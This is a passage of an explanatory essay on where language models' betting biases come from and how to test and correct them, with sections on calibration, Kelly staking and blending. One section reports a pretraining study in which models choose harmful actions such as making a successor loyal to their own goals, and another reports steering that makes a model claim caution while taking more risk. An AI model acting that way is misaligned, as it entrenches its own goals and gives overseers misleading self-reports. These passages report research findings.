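*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, seems to point the other way. It compared models before and after further training, testing for the certainty effect, belief bias and the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

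In one certainty question, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In another, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Both chances are four times as large in the second question, so someone who follows expected utility should choose the same prize each time. People often switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The bias score is the increase in the share of answers that choose the $3,000 from the first question to the second.

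Instruction tuning raised this score from 0.03 to 0.29 for Mistral. T5's score rose from 0.09 to 0.17, which could be chance. The original GPT-3 scored zero, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a later version that had also learned from human feedback scored 0.67, although OpenAI may have changed other things between versions.

The two studies are compatible because the 2023 study measured how strong each bias was before and after tuning, while the 2025 study compared tuned models with one another. Tuning could strengthen biases in general while pretraining determines which ones appear and in which direction. The developers' own models fit this explanation. After tuning, the belief-bias score for valid arguments went from −0.03 to 0.50 for T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 for OLMo. Swapping the instruction data did not reverse the direction of either change.

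A simple test may also miss a tendency in a base model, which has had only pretraining. In early trials, the base models kept asking questions instead of answering them, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each possible answer. They also tried adding a few unrelated example questions and answers before the test, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. With these examples, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without them.

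The examples did not change the model's weights, so pretraining had probably already supplied the tendency. A base model may therefore show no longshot bias only because the prompt did not make the task clear. This can't explain every case, because the other base models' scores stayed low.

### What human raters add

Bini and colleagues suggested that human feedback made models' preferences more human-like, but this has not been tested. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters tended to find more typical answers more helpful. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and measured typicality by the probability a pretrained model gave to an answer's words.

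Their theory describes how this taste would affect training. Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. Among equally good answers, training then raises the base model's probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

and rescales them to sum to one. If γ is 2, two equally good answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%. The researchers estimated α at about 0.6, so γ is greater than one and common answers become more common.

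When asked to name a winner, a model trained on such rewards would name the favourite more often, which is the opposite of a longshot bias. When asked for a probability, it might give the figure people usually write, which could be too high or too low for a particular outsider.

Zhang and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name American states and give each answer a probability. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large public collection of web text. This task didn't involve forecasting, but a model that answered "who will win the league?" in the same way would overrate famous clubs because people write about them more.

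The effect of raters is hard to isolate because the reward model that learns from their choices is itself built on a pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They compared two from the same developer that had learned from the same human choices. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "freedom" highest. The researchers traced this kind of difference to the pretrained models. A betting bias that first appears after human feedback could therefore have come from the reward model's pretraining rather than from the raters.

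Later training can also move a model closer to textbook behaviour. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predicted people's decisions. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, the tuned version was more accurate in about twice as many model pairs as the base version. In repeated games such as bargaining, the base version was more accurate in 213 of 235 comparisons.

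Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning shifts predictions towards what theory recommends. People roughly follow the theory in simple choices but depart from it once they start reacting to an opponent's earlier moves. If that is right, a closer match with people's lottery choices is not evidence of a human bias, since a model that always picked the better lottery could also match people fairly well. The argument is also a reason to test base models for loss chasing, which is likewise a reaction to earlier events and so cannot occur in a single bet.

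### A human pattern learned from arithmetic

A sixth route doesn't require any biased sentences. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small model only on a million equations such as 0.5*100=+50. They then fitted its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses internally to represent its input, to people's choices between gambles. The embeddings explained 71% of the variation in one large set of choices, compared with 52% for prospect theory, the standard psychological account.

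When the researchers reduced the embeddings for probabilities to a single scale, the result resembled human probability weighting. They fitted it with a common formula,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is now the curvature of the weighting function, and a value of one means no distortion. The best fit was 0.58, which turns a 1% chance into a weight of 6.2%. A classic estimate for people choosing between gains, 0.61, gives 5.5%.

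The model never chose a gamble, so this doesn't show that it would bet like a person. Its equations also had some human influence. The researchers matched the probabilities to how often English phrases express different chances, which made values near zero and one common. The amounts of money followed a pattern found in payments from British bank accounts. When the researchers used evenly spread numbers instead, the embeddings predicted choices almost as well but showed less of the human distortion.

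The mix of numbers in ordinary text might teach a model to distort small chances even if every statement in that text is accurate, and removing tipsters' columns would not prevent that.

### Tracing a judgment to the text

The simplest way to connect a model's judgments with its training text is to look for a correlation, as Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did for political opinions in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and used another model to classify each document's position on eight policy issues. They measured the text's position as (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of documents for and against a policy. This measure correlated with the models' own positions at 0.88. Most base models already showed the pattern.

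Researchers could use the same method to count documents that recommend longshots and documents that warn against them. But a correlation between these counts and a model's bets would not show which documents affected the model, or whether something else in the text did. Ceron and colleagues also found that different pretraining collections contained very similar positions. If the same is true of betting, comparing models trained on ordinary collections would reveal little, because they would all have been trained on a similar mix of tips and warnings.

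Some collections leave out part of the text about gambling. The developers of RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages used to train the Falcon models, blocked certain categories of site. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists 1,365 links in the gambling category, which it describes as "online casino". A newspaper's racing page would not fit that description, so Falcon's training text probably still includes plenty about horses' chances.

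### Editing the text and training again

Changing the training text gives stronger evidence. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took partly trained versions of the open model OLMo 2, edited the next batch of documents, and repeated that stretch of training. In one experiment, they found professions that the model associated with men or women and swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. This narrowed the gap between the model's accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype and its accuracy on sentences that broke it.

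Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to remove all the relevant text. To stop the model learning facts such as the capital of France, they replaced documents that mentioned both France and Paris. This affected up to 5% of the documents and reduced learning, but accuracy stayed at least 30 percentage points above a simple guess. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but those made up 17–44% of the documents.

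An experiment on betting would have the same problem. Removing only articles about longshots might leave the bias in place, while removing everything about sport would leave a model with no information about the teams. The experiment would also need more than one run of each version, because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated identical training, due to small variations in how the computation ran.

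Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their subject was writing about AI itself, and whether a model that reads about AI systems behaving badly will behave badly too. Each test question offered a safe action and a harmful one, such as making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. Before any later training, the models chose the harmful action at these rates:

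| Pretraining text | Questions matched by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about safe AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing existing text, although the additions made up only about 1% of the training data. Similarly, a small amount of accurate writing about longshots might outweigh many bad tips. But Tice and colleagues wrote an average of about 2,800 documents about safe behaviour for each matched question, and ordinary text is unlikely to contain warnings about longshots at nearly that concentration.

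The effects partly survived later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the safe examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on unchanged text. Oddly, the model pretrained on extra harmful examples did better after later training than the one pretrained on unchanged text, so testing only the finished assistant would have given the wrong impression of how those examples affected it in pretraining.

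### A test for betting

Researchers could combine these methods to test for inheritance. They would start with an open model and prepare several versions of its pretraining text:

1. the original text;
2. the text without betting opinions, such as tipsters' columns, previews and forum threads;
3. the text without betting prices, including morning lines;
4. the text without an equal amount of writing about sport that has nothing to do with betting;
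5. the text with extra articles that talk up outsiders;
6. the text with extra articles that report accurately how often outsiders win.

They would replace whatever they removed with other documents to keep the amount of text the same in every version. The fourth version is a control to test whether removing any large body of sports writing has the same effect.

This would be expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so training the first four versions three times each would take about 240,000 hours. The last two could cost less, because Tice and colleagues found that adding documents during only the final tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Removals would have to cover all of pretraining, because leaving out articles later doesn't make a model unlearn similar ones from earlier in training. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*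 (2026) proposes using very small models to study cheaply how changes to a corpus affect social bias. Such models could help with a pilot study but might be too weak to forecast races.

Researchers would give each version the same test before instruction tuning, after it, and after training on human preferences. For the last stage, they would use two sets of preferences from different raters and build the reward models on the same base model. They would start the base models' prompts with a few unrelated questions to establish the format.

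The researchers could use past races for the test, because they could find the results in the training text and remove them. That would give them thousands of outsiders without waiting for new races. The model would see each runner's record, with or without its name, and with real odds, false odds or none. It would also forecast the weather. Before looking for bias, the researchers would need to check that the model's race forecasts were better than giving every runner the same chance.

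| Route | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Imitating biased judgments | The error appears without names or odds, shrinks when betting opinions are removed and grows when they are added |
| Copying odds | Forecasts follow false odds, or the error appears only with names and shrinks when prices are removed |
| Raters' tastes | The error appears after training on preferences and differs between the two sets of raters |
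| Caution or noise | The same error appears in weather forecasts, whatever betting text the model has read |
| Cues in the prompt | The error changes when the researchers reword the question |
| The mix of numbers in text | The error survives every change to the betting text but shifts when small probabilities become more or less common in the rest |

Removing betting text from the training data is a more important test than adding it. If adding tips made the error worse, that would show only that a model can learn the bias from such text, as it might learn any claim repeated often enough. To show that existing models learned it this way, the researchers would have to reduce the error by removing ordinary betting text. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance of winning. If the model trained on the original text estimated 4%, the one trained without betting opinions estimated 3%, and the control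 estimated 4%, those opinions would account for half of the error.

The error could also grow when the opinions are removed. Forum threads and columns include complaints about poor value and advice to avoid longshots, and a filter for betting terms would remove these along with the tips. A larger error would mean that, on balance, bettors' writing had been making the model's forecasts more accurate.

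## What would make a model unbiased rather than merely unemotional?

Sellers of betting software often argue that a program bets better than a person because it has no feelings. Digital Today reports that in March 2026 the news site CoinDesk covered Polystrat, a program that trades on Polymarket for its owner. According to the copy of the article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the key difference from human traders is that "machines are less emotional and better at sticking to consistent strategies."

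Chainlink's *AI Agents in Prediction Markets*, a page from a company that supplies data to blockchain programs, makes the stronger claim that removing human emotion leads to "more objective probability scoring". According to its disclaimer, a language model wrote the page or helped substantially. Planet Sport's *How AI can help you supercharge your sports betting odds* attributes backing a favourite team and chasing losses to emotion, and recommends AI because it relies "solely on data and logic".

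Alan Levy bet $1 million that his company's AI would beat a professional gambler at predicting a college basketball tournament. He explained that "data, we feel, will beat humans" (quoted in Pells, 2025, *Can AI help you win your March Madness bracket?*). His argument is about information rather than emotion, and results can test it. The claim that a model is unbiased because it has no emotions is harder to defend, because emotion is only one cause of betting errors and several others affect programs just as much.

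### Errors that need no feeling

A single line of code can produce a longshot bias. The cautious model described earlier multiplies the log-odds of every correct forecast by 0.8, which is enough to make outsiders look like better bets than they are.

Copying market prices can have the same effect. One source told Vice that ChatGPT draws on its training data and online sources, and so takes a consensus view of the betting market. If the consensus overprices longshots, a forecaster who copies it will too. A program that copies prices can also repeat bettors' emotional errors if their excitement helped set those prices.

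Unrepresentative data is another cause of bias. In European football, home advantage weakened at the end of the 2019–20 season, when pandemic rules restricted crowds. Grady and colleagues note that this biased older forecasting models, whose data came from matches with normal crowds.

Programs can also bet on streaks. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes how betting agents from a company called Sire can react to an ace in a tennis match by betting that the next serve will also be an ace. This could be a good bet if the odds don't yet reflect how well the player is serving. If they do, the agent is counting recent form twice, the error Moskowitz found among sports bettors.

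The industry knows about some of these problems. *AI Agents Take The Reins Of Prediction Markets* describes limits on Polystrat designed to stop a single "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, from causing financial ruin. Chainlink promises objective forecasts only "as long as the underlying data feeds and training models remain robust." But a forecaster with good data and a sound method would be accurate with or without emotions.

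### Are models unemotional?

The premise that models are unemotional is also doubtful. Researchers can test whether emotional language, or activity inside a model that is linked to emotion, changes its bets, even if they don't know whether the model feels anything.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested how induced emotions affect a model's choices between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. They mostly used Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before it answers. In people, anger tends to increase risk-taking in such choices and fear tends to reduce it. The researchers induced an emotion either by describing it in the prompt and telling the model to take it on, or by adding a direction associated with the emotion to the model's activations.

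With a neutral prompt, Qwen3 closely followed the average payoffs, switching sharply to the gamble once it was worth more on average than the sure amount. Prompts describing fear almost stopped it gambling, whatever the gamble was worth. Prompts describing anger made it accept gambles worth less than the sure amount. The weight the model gave to each stated chance nearly matched that chance under a neutral prompt, but fear prompts made it give little weight even to high chances. They also made it turn down every gamble that could lose money as well as win it.

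The effects of changing the activations were smaller and less reliable, but looked more human. Adding fear this way made the model more cautious, but it still gambled more often when the gamble paid better.

When a prompt asks for an emotion, the model may be acting. In the researchers' illustration, the model works out that it should gamble and then declines because "the user wants me to show fear". A model that plays a frightened person on request is following instructions, which isn't a bias in the ordinary sense. The effects of changing the activations are harder to explain as acting because the prompt contains no such request. Still, these results come mainly from one small model, and because the researchers induced the emotions directly, the results don't show that losing a bet would have the same effect.

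Bettors are more likely to describe their own feelings than to assign feelings to the model. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested emotional openings written in the user's voice and found that more intense emotion changed the model's behaviour only modestly more. A researcher could compare the stakes a model recommends after "I've lost £200 today" and after "I've lost £200 today and I feel sick". Both prompts give the same financial information, so any consistent difference would come from the stated feeling.

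In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They use the term "functional emotions" for "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion" that depend on such representations. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

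*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests that representations interpreted as emotions may instead track features of a situation, such as how tight the constraints are and whether an action can be undone. They would resemble emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional language. In a betting experiment, activity that researchers had labelled "desperation" might only track a small bankroll and few remaining matches. Steering experiments can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict that changing this activity will change what the model does. Under either interpretation, a model could bet more wildly when it is nearly out of money.

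### Four standards for an unbiased forecaster

If a lack of emotion isn't enough, "unbiased" needs a definition that researchers can test. At least four exist, and a forecaster can meet some while failing others.

Coherence means that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a home win 60%, a draw 25% and an away win 25%, which add up to 110%. By its own figures, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns €1 after a home win, and 25 cents each for similar tickets on a draw and an away win. Someone who sells it all three tickets collects €1.10 and pays out €1 whatever the result. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Grady and colleagues trace the use of such arguments to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who interpreted degrees of belief through betting behaviour.

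A model can give coherent probabilities without knowing anything about football. If it gave every home side a 10% chance of winning, every draw 10% and every away side 80%, its probabilities would be coherent, since they add up to 100%, but they would be badly wrong.

**Calibration** means that forecast probabilities match how often outcomes occur, but it doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose home sides have a 60% chance of winning in half of a league's matches and a 30% chance in the rest, while 25% of all matches are draws and 30% are away wins. A model could give the right chance for every home side but always give 25% for the draw and 30% for the away side. Its home, draw and away forecasts would each be calibrated, but the three probabilities would add up to 115% in some matches and 85% in others.

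**Indifference to irrelevant wording** means that the forecast stays the same when the question changes in a way that carries no information about the event. The probabilities given for "Will Spain win?" and "Will Spain fail to win?" should add up to 100%, and neither should change because the user is angry. A calibrated model can fail this test. Suppose a team's true chance of winning is 60% in half its matches and 40% in the other half. The model might give the right figure under one wording and always give 50% under another. Both sets of forecasts would be calibrated, but they would differ by ten points for every match.

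**No predictable error once the price is known** is the most demanding of the four. Researchers can check it with a regression:

y − p = a + b·q + c·p + e

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, p is the model's forecast, q is the probability implied by the price when the forecast was made, and e is the part of the error that nobody could have predicted. If the model has already made full use of the price, then a, b and c are all zero. Suppose instead that the price is exactly right and the model's forecast is the price plus random noise. Then a is 0, b is 1 and c is −1, and the equation reduces to y = q + e, so anyone who knows the price can ignore the model's forecast.

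The regression can't separate b from c if the model copies the price exactly, and it can't estimate c if the model always gives the same answer. In those cases the researcher has to leave out the term in p. The simpler regression still detects a copied longshot bias, because the errors are then negative at low prices and positive at high ones. It detects only errors that follow a straight line, so checking calibration in narrow price ranges is still useful.

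A model can meet this standard without knowing everything. If the model and the market both miss an injury, the price doesn't reveal the error.

### Calibrated and still losing money

Suppose a team's true chance of winning is 60% in half of all matches and 40% in the other half, with no draws. The prices imply 55% and 45%, the bookmaker takes no margin, and the model predicts 50% every time. The model is calibrated because half of these teams win, but the prices are miscalibrated because teams priced at 55% win 60% of the time.

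The model still loses money at these prices. The weaker team's odds are 2.22, which is good value for a forecaster who thinks it has a 50% chance, and the Kelly fraction for that forecast is 9.1% of the bankroll. But the weaker team wins only 40% of the time, so the bet returns an average of 89 cents per euro staked. The model will back the weaker team in every match, and anyone who saw only its bets would think it preferred underdogs.

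Grady and colleagues give a general formula for how fast a bankroll grows when the odds are fair and the bettor stakes according to their own forecasts:

growth = KL(truth, price) − KL(truth, model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast is from the truth. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the true chance divided by the forecast for each outcome, multiply by the true chance, and add the results. For a team with a 60% chance:

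KL(truth, price) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0051

KL(truth, model) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201

The growth rate is therefore −0.0150, a loss of about 1.5% in log wealth per bet. The figures are the same when the team's chance is 40%, because its opponent then has the 60% chance. This is what happens to €100 over 100 matches if the stronger team wins 60 of them:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Growth per bet | Final bankroll |
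|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true chances | 60% or 40% | 0.2400 | +0.5% | €166 |
| Copies the prices | 55% or 45% | 0.2425 | 0 | €100 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 0.2500 | −1.5% | €22 |

The bankrolls differ enormously, although the model's Brier score is only 0.0075 worse than the market's. Bankroll growth depends on whether the model is closer to the truth than the price is. A model could become more accurate every year and still lose money because the market was improving too.

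The regression reveals the problem that the calibration check misses. The model's forecasts are ten points too low when the price is 55% and ten points too high when it is 45%. This gives y − p = −1 + 2q, plus the unpredictable part. The slope of 2 means the best forecast is twice as far from 50% as the price is.

Grady and colleagues warn that a forecaster who is more accurate than the public on average can still be ruined by misjudging the advantage on some bets. Bettors stake most where their forecasts differ most from the price, and a large difference is often a sign that the forecast is wrong.

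### How much risk should a model take?

Results can show that a forecast was too high or too low, but not that someone likes risk too much. Someone who needs $5 for the bus home has a good reason to take a certain $5 over a 10% chance of $100, while someone with money to spare has a good reason to gamble. When a model bets for a user or advises them, it is reasonable to judge its preferences by how well they match the user's stated aims.

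Many economists would object that expected utility is already the norm for choices under risk. It follows from four axioms, which Tak and colleagues used to test models. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that no change in the chances could make up for them. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse the choice between them.

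Breaking these rules can cost money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up back at the original option with less money. On this view, a model that copied a user's habit of overweighting small chances would help that user waste money.

However, expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't specify how much risk to take. Tak and colleagues describe the value of winning x dollars as x raised to the power ρ. A person whose ρ is one cares only about average winnings and takes the 10% chance of $100 over the certain $5, while a person whose ρ is below about 0.77 takes the $5. Both sets of preferences satisfy all four axioms. Always maximising average winnings, as Qwen3 did by default, is therefore only one of many consistent policies, and would be the wrong one for a user who can't afford to lose.

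Expected utility is more useful as a check within the standard of fidelity. If a user's instructions contradict one another, the model can point out what the user could lose as a result and ask which aim matters more. But a model that faithfully served the stated aim "I want to win back the £200 I lost" would chase losses. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model prioritize limits the user set before the betting began.

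There is only weak evidence that current models adapt to how much risk users want to take. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models questionnaires about risk, choices between lotteries, and real people's dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. Of these models, 29 answered competently and consistently enough to interpret. On lotteries with a $10 prize, these 29 often calculated each option's average payout and chose the higher one. They differed from one another only when prizes were at least $1,000.

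A model's answers to a questionnaire designed for people, with questions about activities such as skydiving, predicted how risky its advice would be, but its choices between lotteries did not. Many tests of preference in betting research use small stated gambles, and a model that calculates perfectly in such a test might still give a user reckless or timid advice about a real bet.

The advice also depended on which model the person asked. For each extra point a model scored on the seven-point questionnaire, it recommended the riskier option 5.1 percentage points more often. For each extra point the user scored, the increase was 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of up to about eight points. The models saw only the dilemma, not the user's questionnaire. But people who ask for advice don't usually state their appetite for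 risk, so the advice they get may reflect the model's tendency toward risk instead of their own.

Models respond when a prompt states an attitude to risk, sometimes even when that attitude should make no difference. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. Without any instruction about risk, the models bid too low by 2.67 on average. Telling them to be risk-averse increased the average underbid to 4.71, and telling Claude to seek risk made it overbid by 8.40.

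In another auction experiment, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) had models set the lowest price a seller would accept. With no instructions, they set prices close to those they set when told to be risk-averse. A user who doesn't mention risk may therefore get a cautious agent.

Developers can't check fidelity by asking alone how a model feels about risk. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of four small open models. They measured the models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour in two games, where the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and can lose it by going too far. Steering with directions based on descriptions of risk-takers or of broader personality types changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but the behaviour in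 none of 40. Directions based on the model's own choices in a game changed its behaviour in all 16 tests but barely affected its answers. By combining both kinds, the researchers could make a model report more caution while it took more risk.

This may still be compatible with Fish and colleagues' result that questionnaires predict advice, because they compared different models and measured written advice, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues altered each model internally and measured its choices in games. A questionnaire could be a fair guide to which company's model gives bolder advice and still fail to show whether an adjustment to one model has changed how it bets.

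### What the remedies can fix

Recalibration adjusts a model's forecasts according to how its earlier forecasts turned out. For the cautious model that turned 5% into 8.7%, multiplying the log-odds by 1.25 restores the 5%. The right factor depends on the model and the kind of event. The factor of 1.73 that helped Alur and colleagues' system would turn the same 8.7% into 1.7%, so the model would underrate 5% outsiders by two thirds.

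Recalibration can correct forecasts that are consistently too extreme or too close to 50%, but it can't add information that the model didn't use. For example, if a model always forecasts 50%, multiplying its log-odds by any factor changes nothing, because the log-odds of 50% are zero.

Training on resolved outcomes could teach a model to use more information. Grady and colleagues designed KellyBench so that developers could use it this way, and set aside three earlier Premier League seasons for training. The reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. If the model splits its whole bankroll across the possible results in proportion to its forecasts, and the odds are fair, this change is ln(p/q), where p and q are the model's and the market's probabilities for the result that happened. The model can't control q, so it earns the highest average reward by minimising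 its log loss, which means reporting its actual probability estimates. A reward for average profit would instead favour staking everything on any bet that seemed to have an advantage.

A model learns slowly from outcomes when events are rare. Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of winning and a model must learn to say 1% rather than 3%. The 1% forecast has a lower log loss on average, but it takes about 1,300 such outsiders for its advantage to reach three times the standard error. Three Premier League seasons contain only 1,140 matches, and few of them involve an outsider that weak. Horse racing would provide far more examples. A model trained on old results might also earn its rewards by remembering who won.

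Blending combines a model's forecast with the market price. Bill Benter used this method to bet on horse racing in Hong Kong, as Grady and colleagues recount, to reduce bias in his statistical model and identify horses whose odds were truly too generous. Claude's bet on Burnley in KellyBench, at odds of 8.0, shows how much it can matter. These are the results of averaging the log-odds of its program's forecast and of the 11.8% implied by the price, with different weights:

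| Weight on Claude's program | Blended forecast | Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.1% | 32% of bankroll |
| 50% | 23.0% | 12% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 1.2% |

The right weights depend on how well the model has done against earlier prices, and the regression can estimate them. Moving p to the other side gives y = a + b·q + (1 + c)·p + e, so b is the weight for the price and 1 + c is the weight for the model.

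Blending can also add the market's bias to a forecast. Suppose contracts priced at 5 cents win 3% of the time, and the model correctly forecasts 3%. Giving equal weight to the two log-odds produces 3.9%, which makes an accurate forecast almost a third too high. To avoid this, a developer can fit the weights to past results without requiring them to add up to one. For the model that always forecasts 50%, the best blend gives the log-odds of the price a weight of about 2, which turns 55% into 60%. An ordinary average of 50% and 55% cannot exceed 55%.

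Consistency checks can be done without waiting for a result. For example, the forecasts of 60%, 25% and 25% added up to 110%. Subtracting 3.3 points from each makes them coherent and improves the Brier score whichever result comes up, but only by 0.0033 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Asking a model the same question in two ways can reveal inconsistency, but it can't detect a bias that affects every version of the question. Suppose a model gives Burnley a 20% chance of winning and a 76% chance of failing to win. The second answer implies a 24% chance of winning. Averaging the two gives 22% and reduces the inconsistency, but if the true chance is 12%, the estimate is still ten points too high.

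Giving a model the relevant research doesn't reliably help either. Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 papers on sports prediction and betting markets for its football season, and it still lost money on average.
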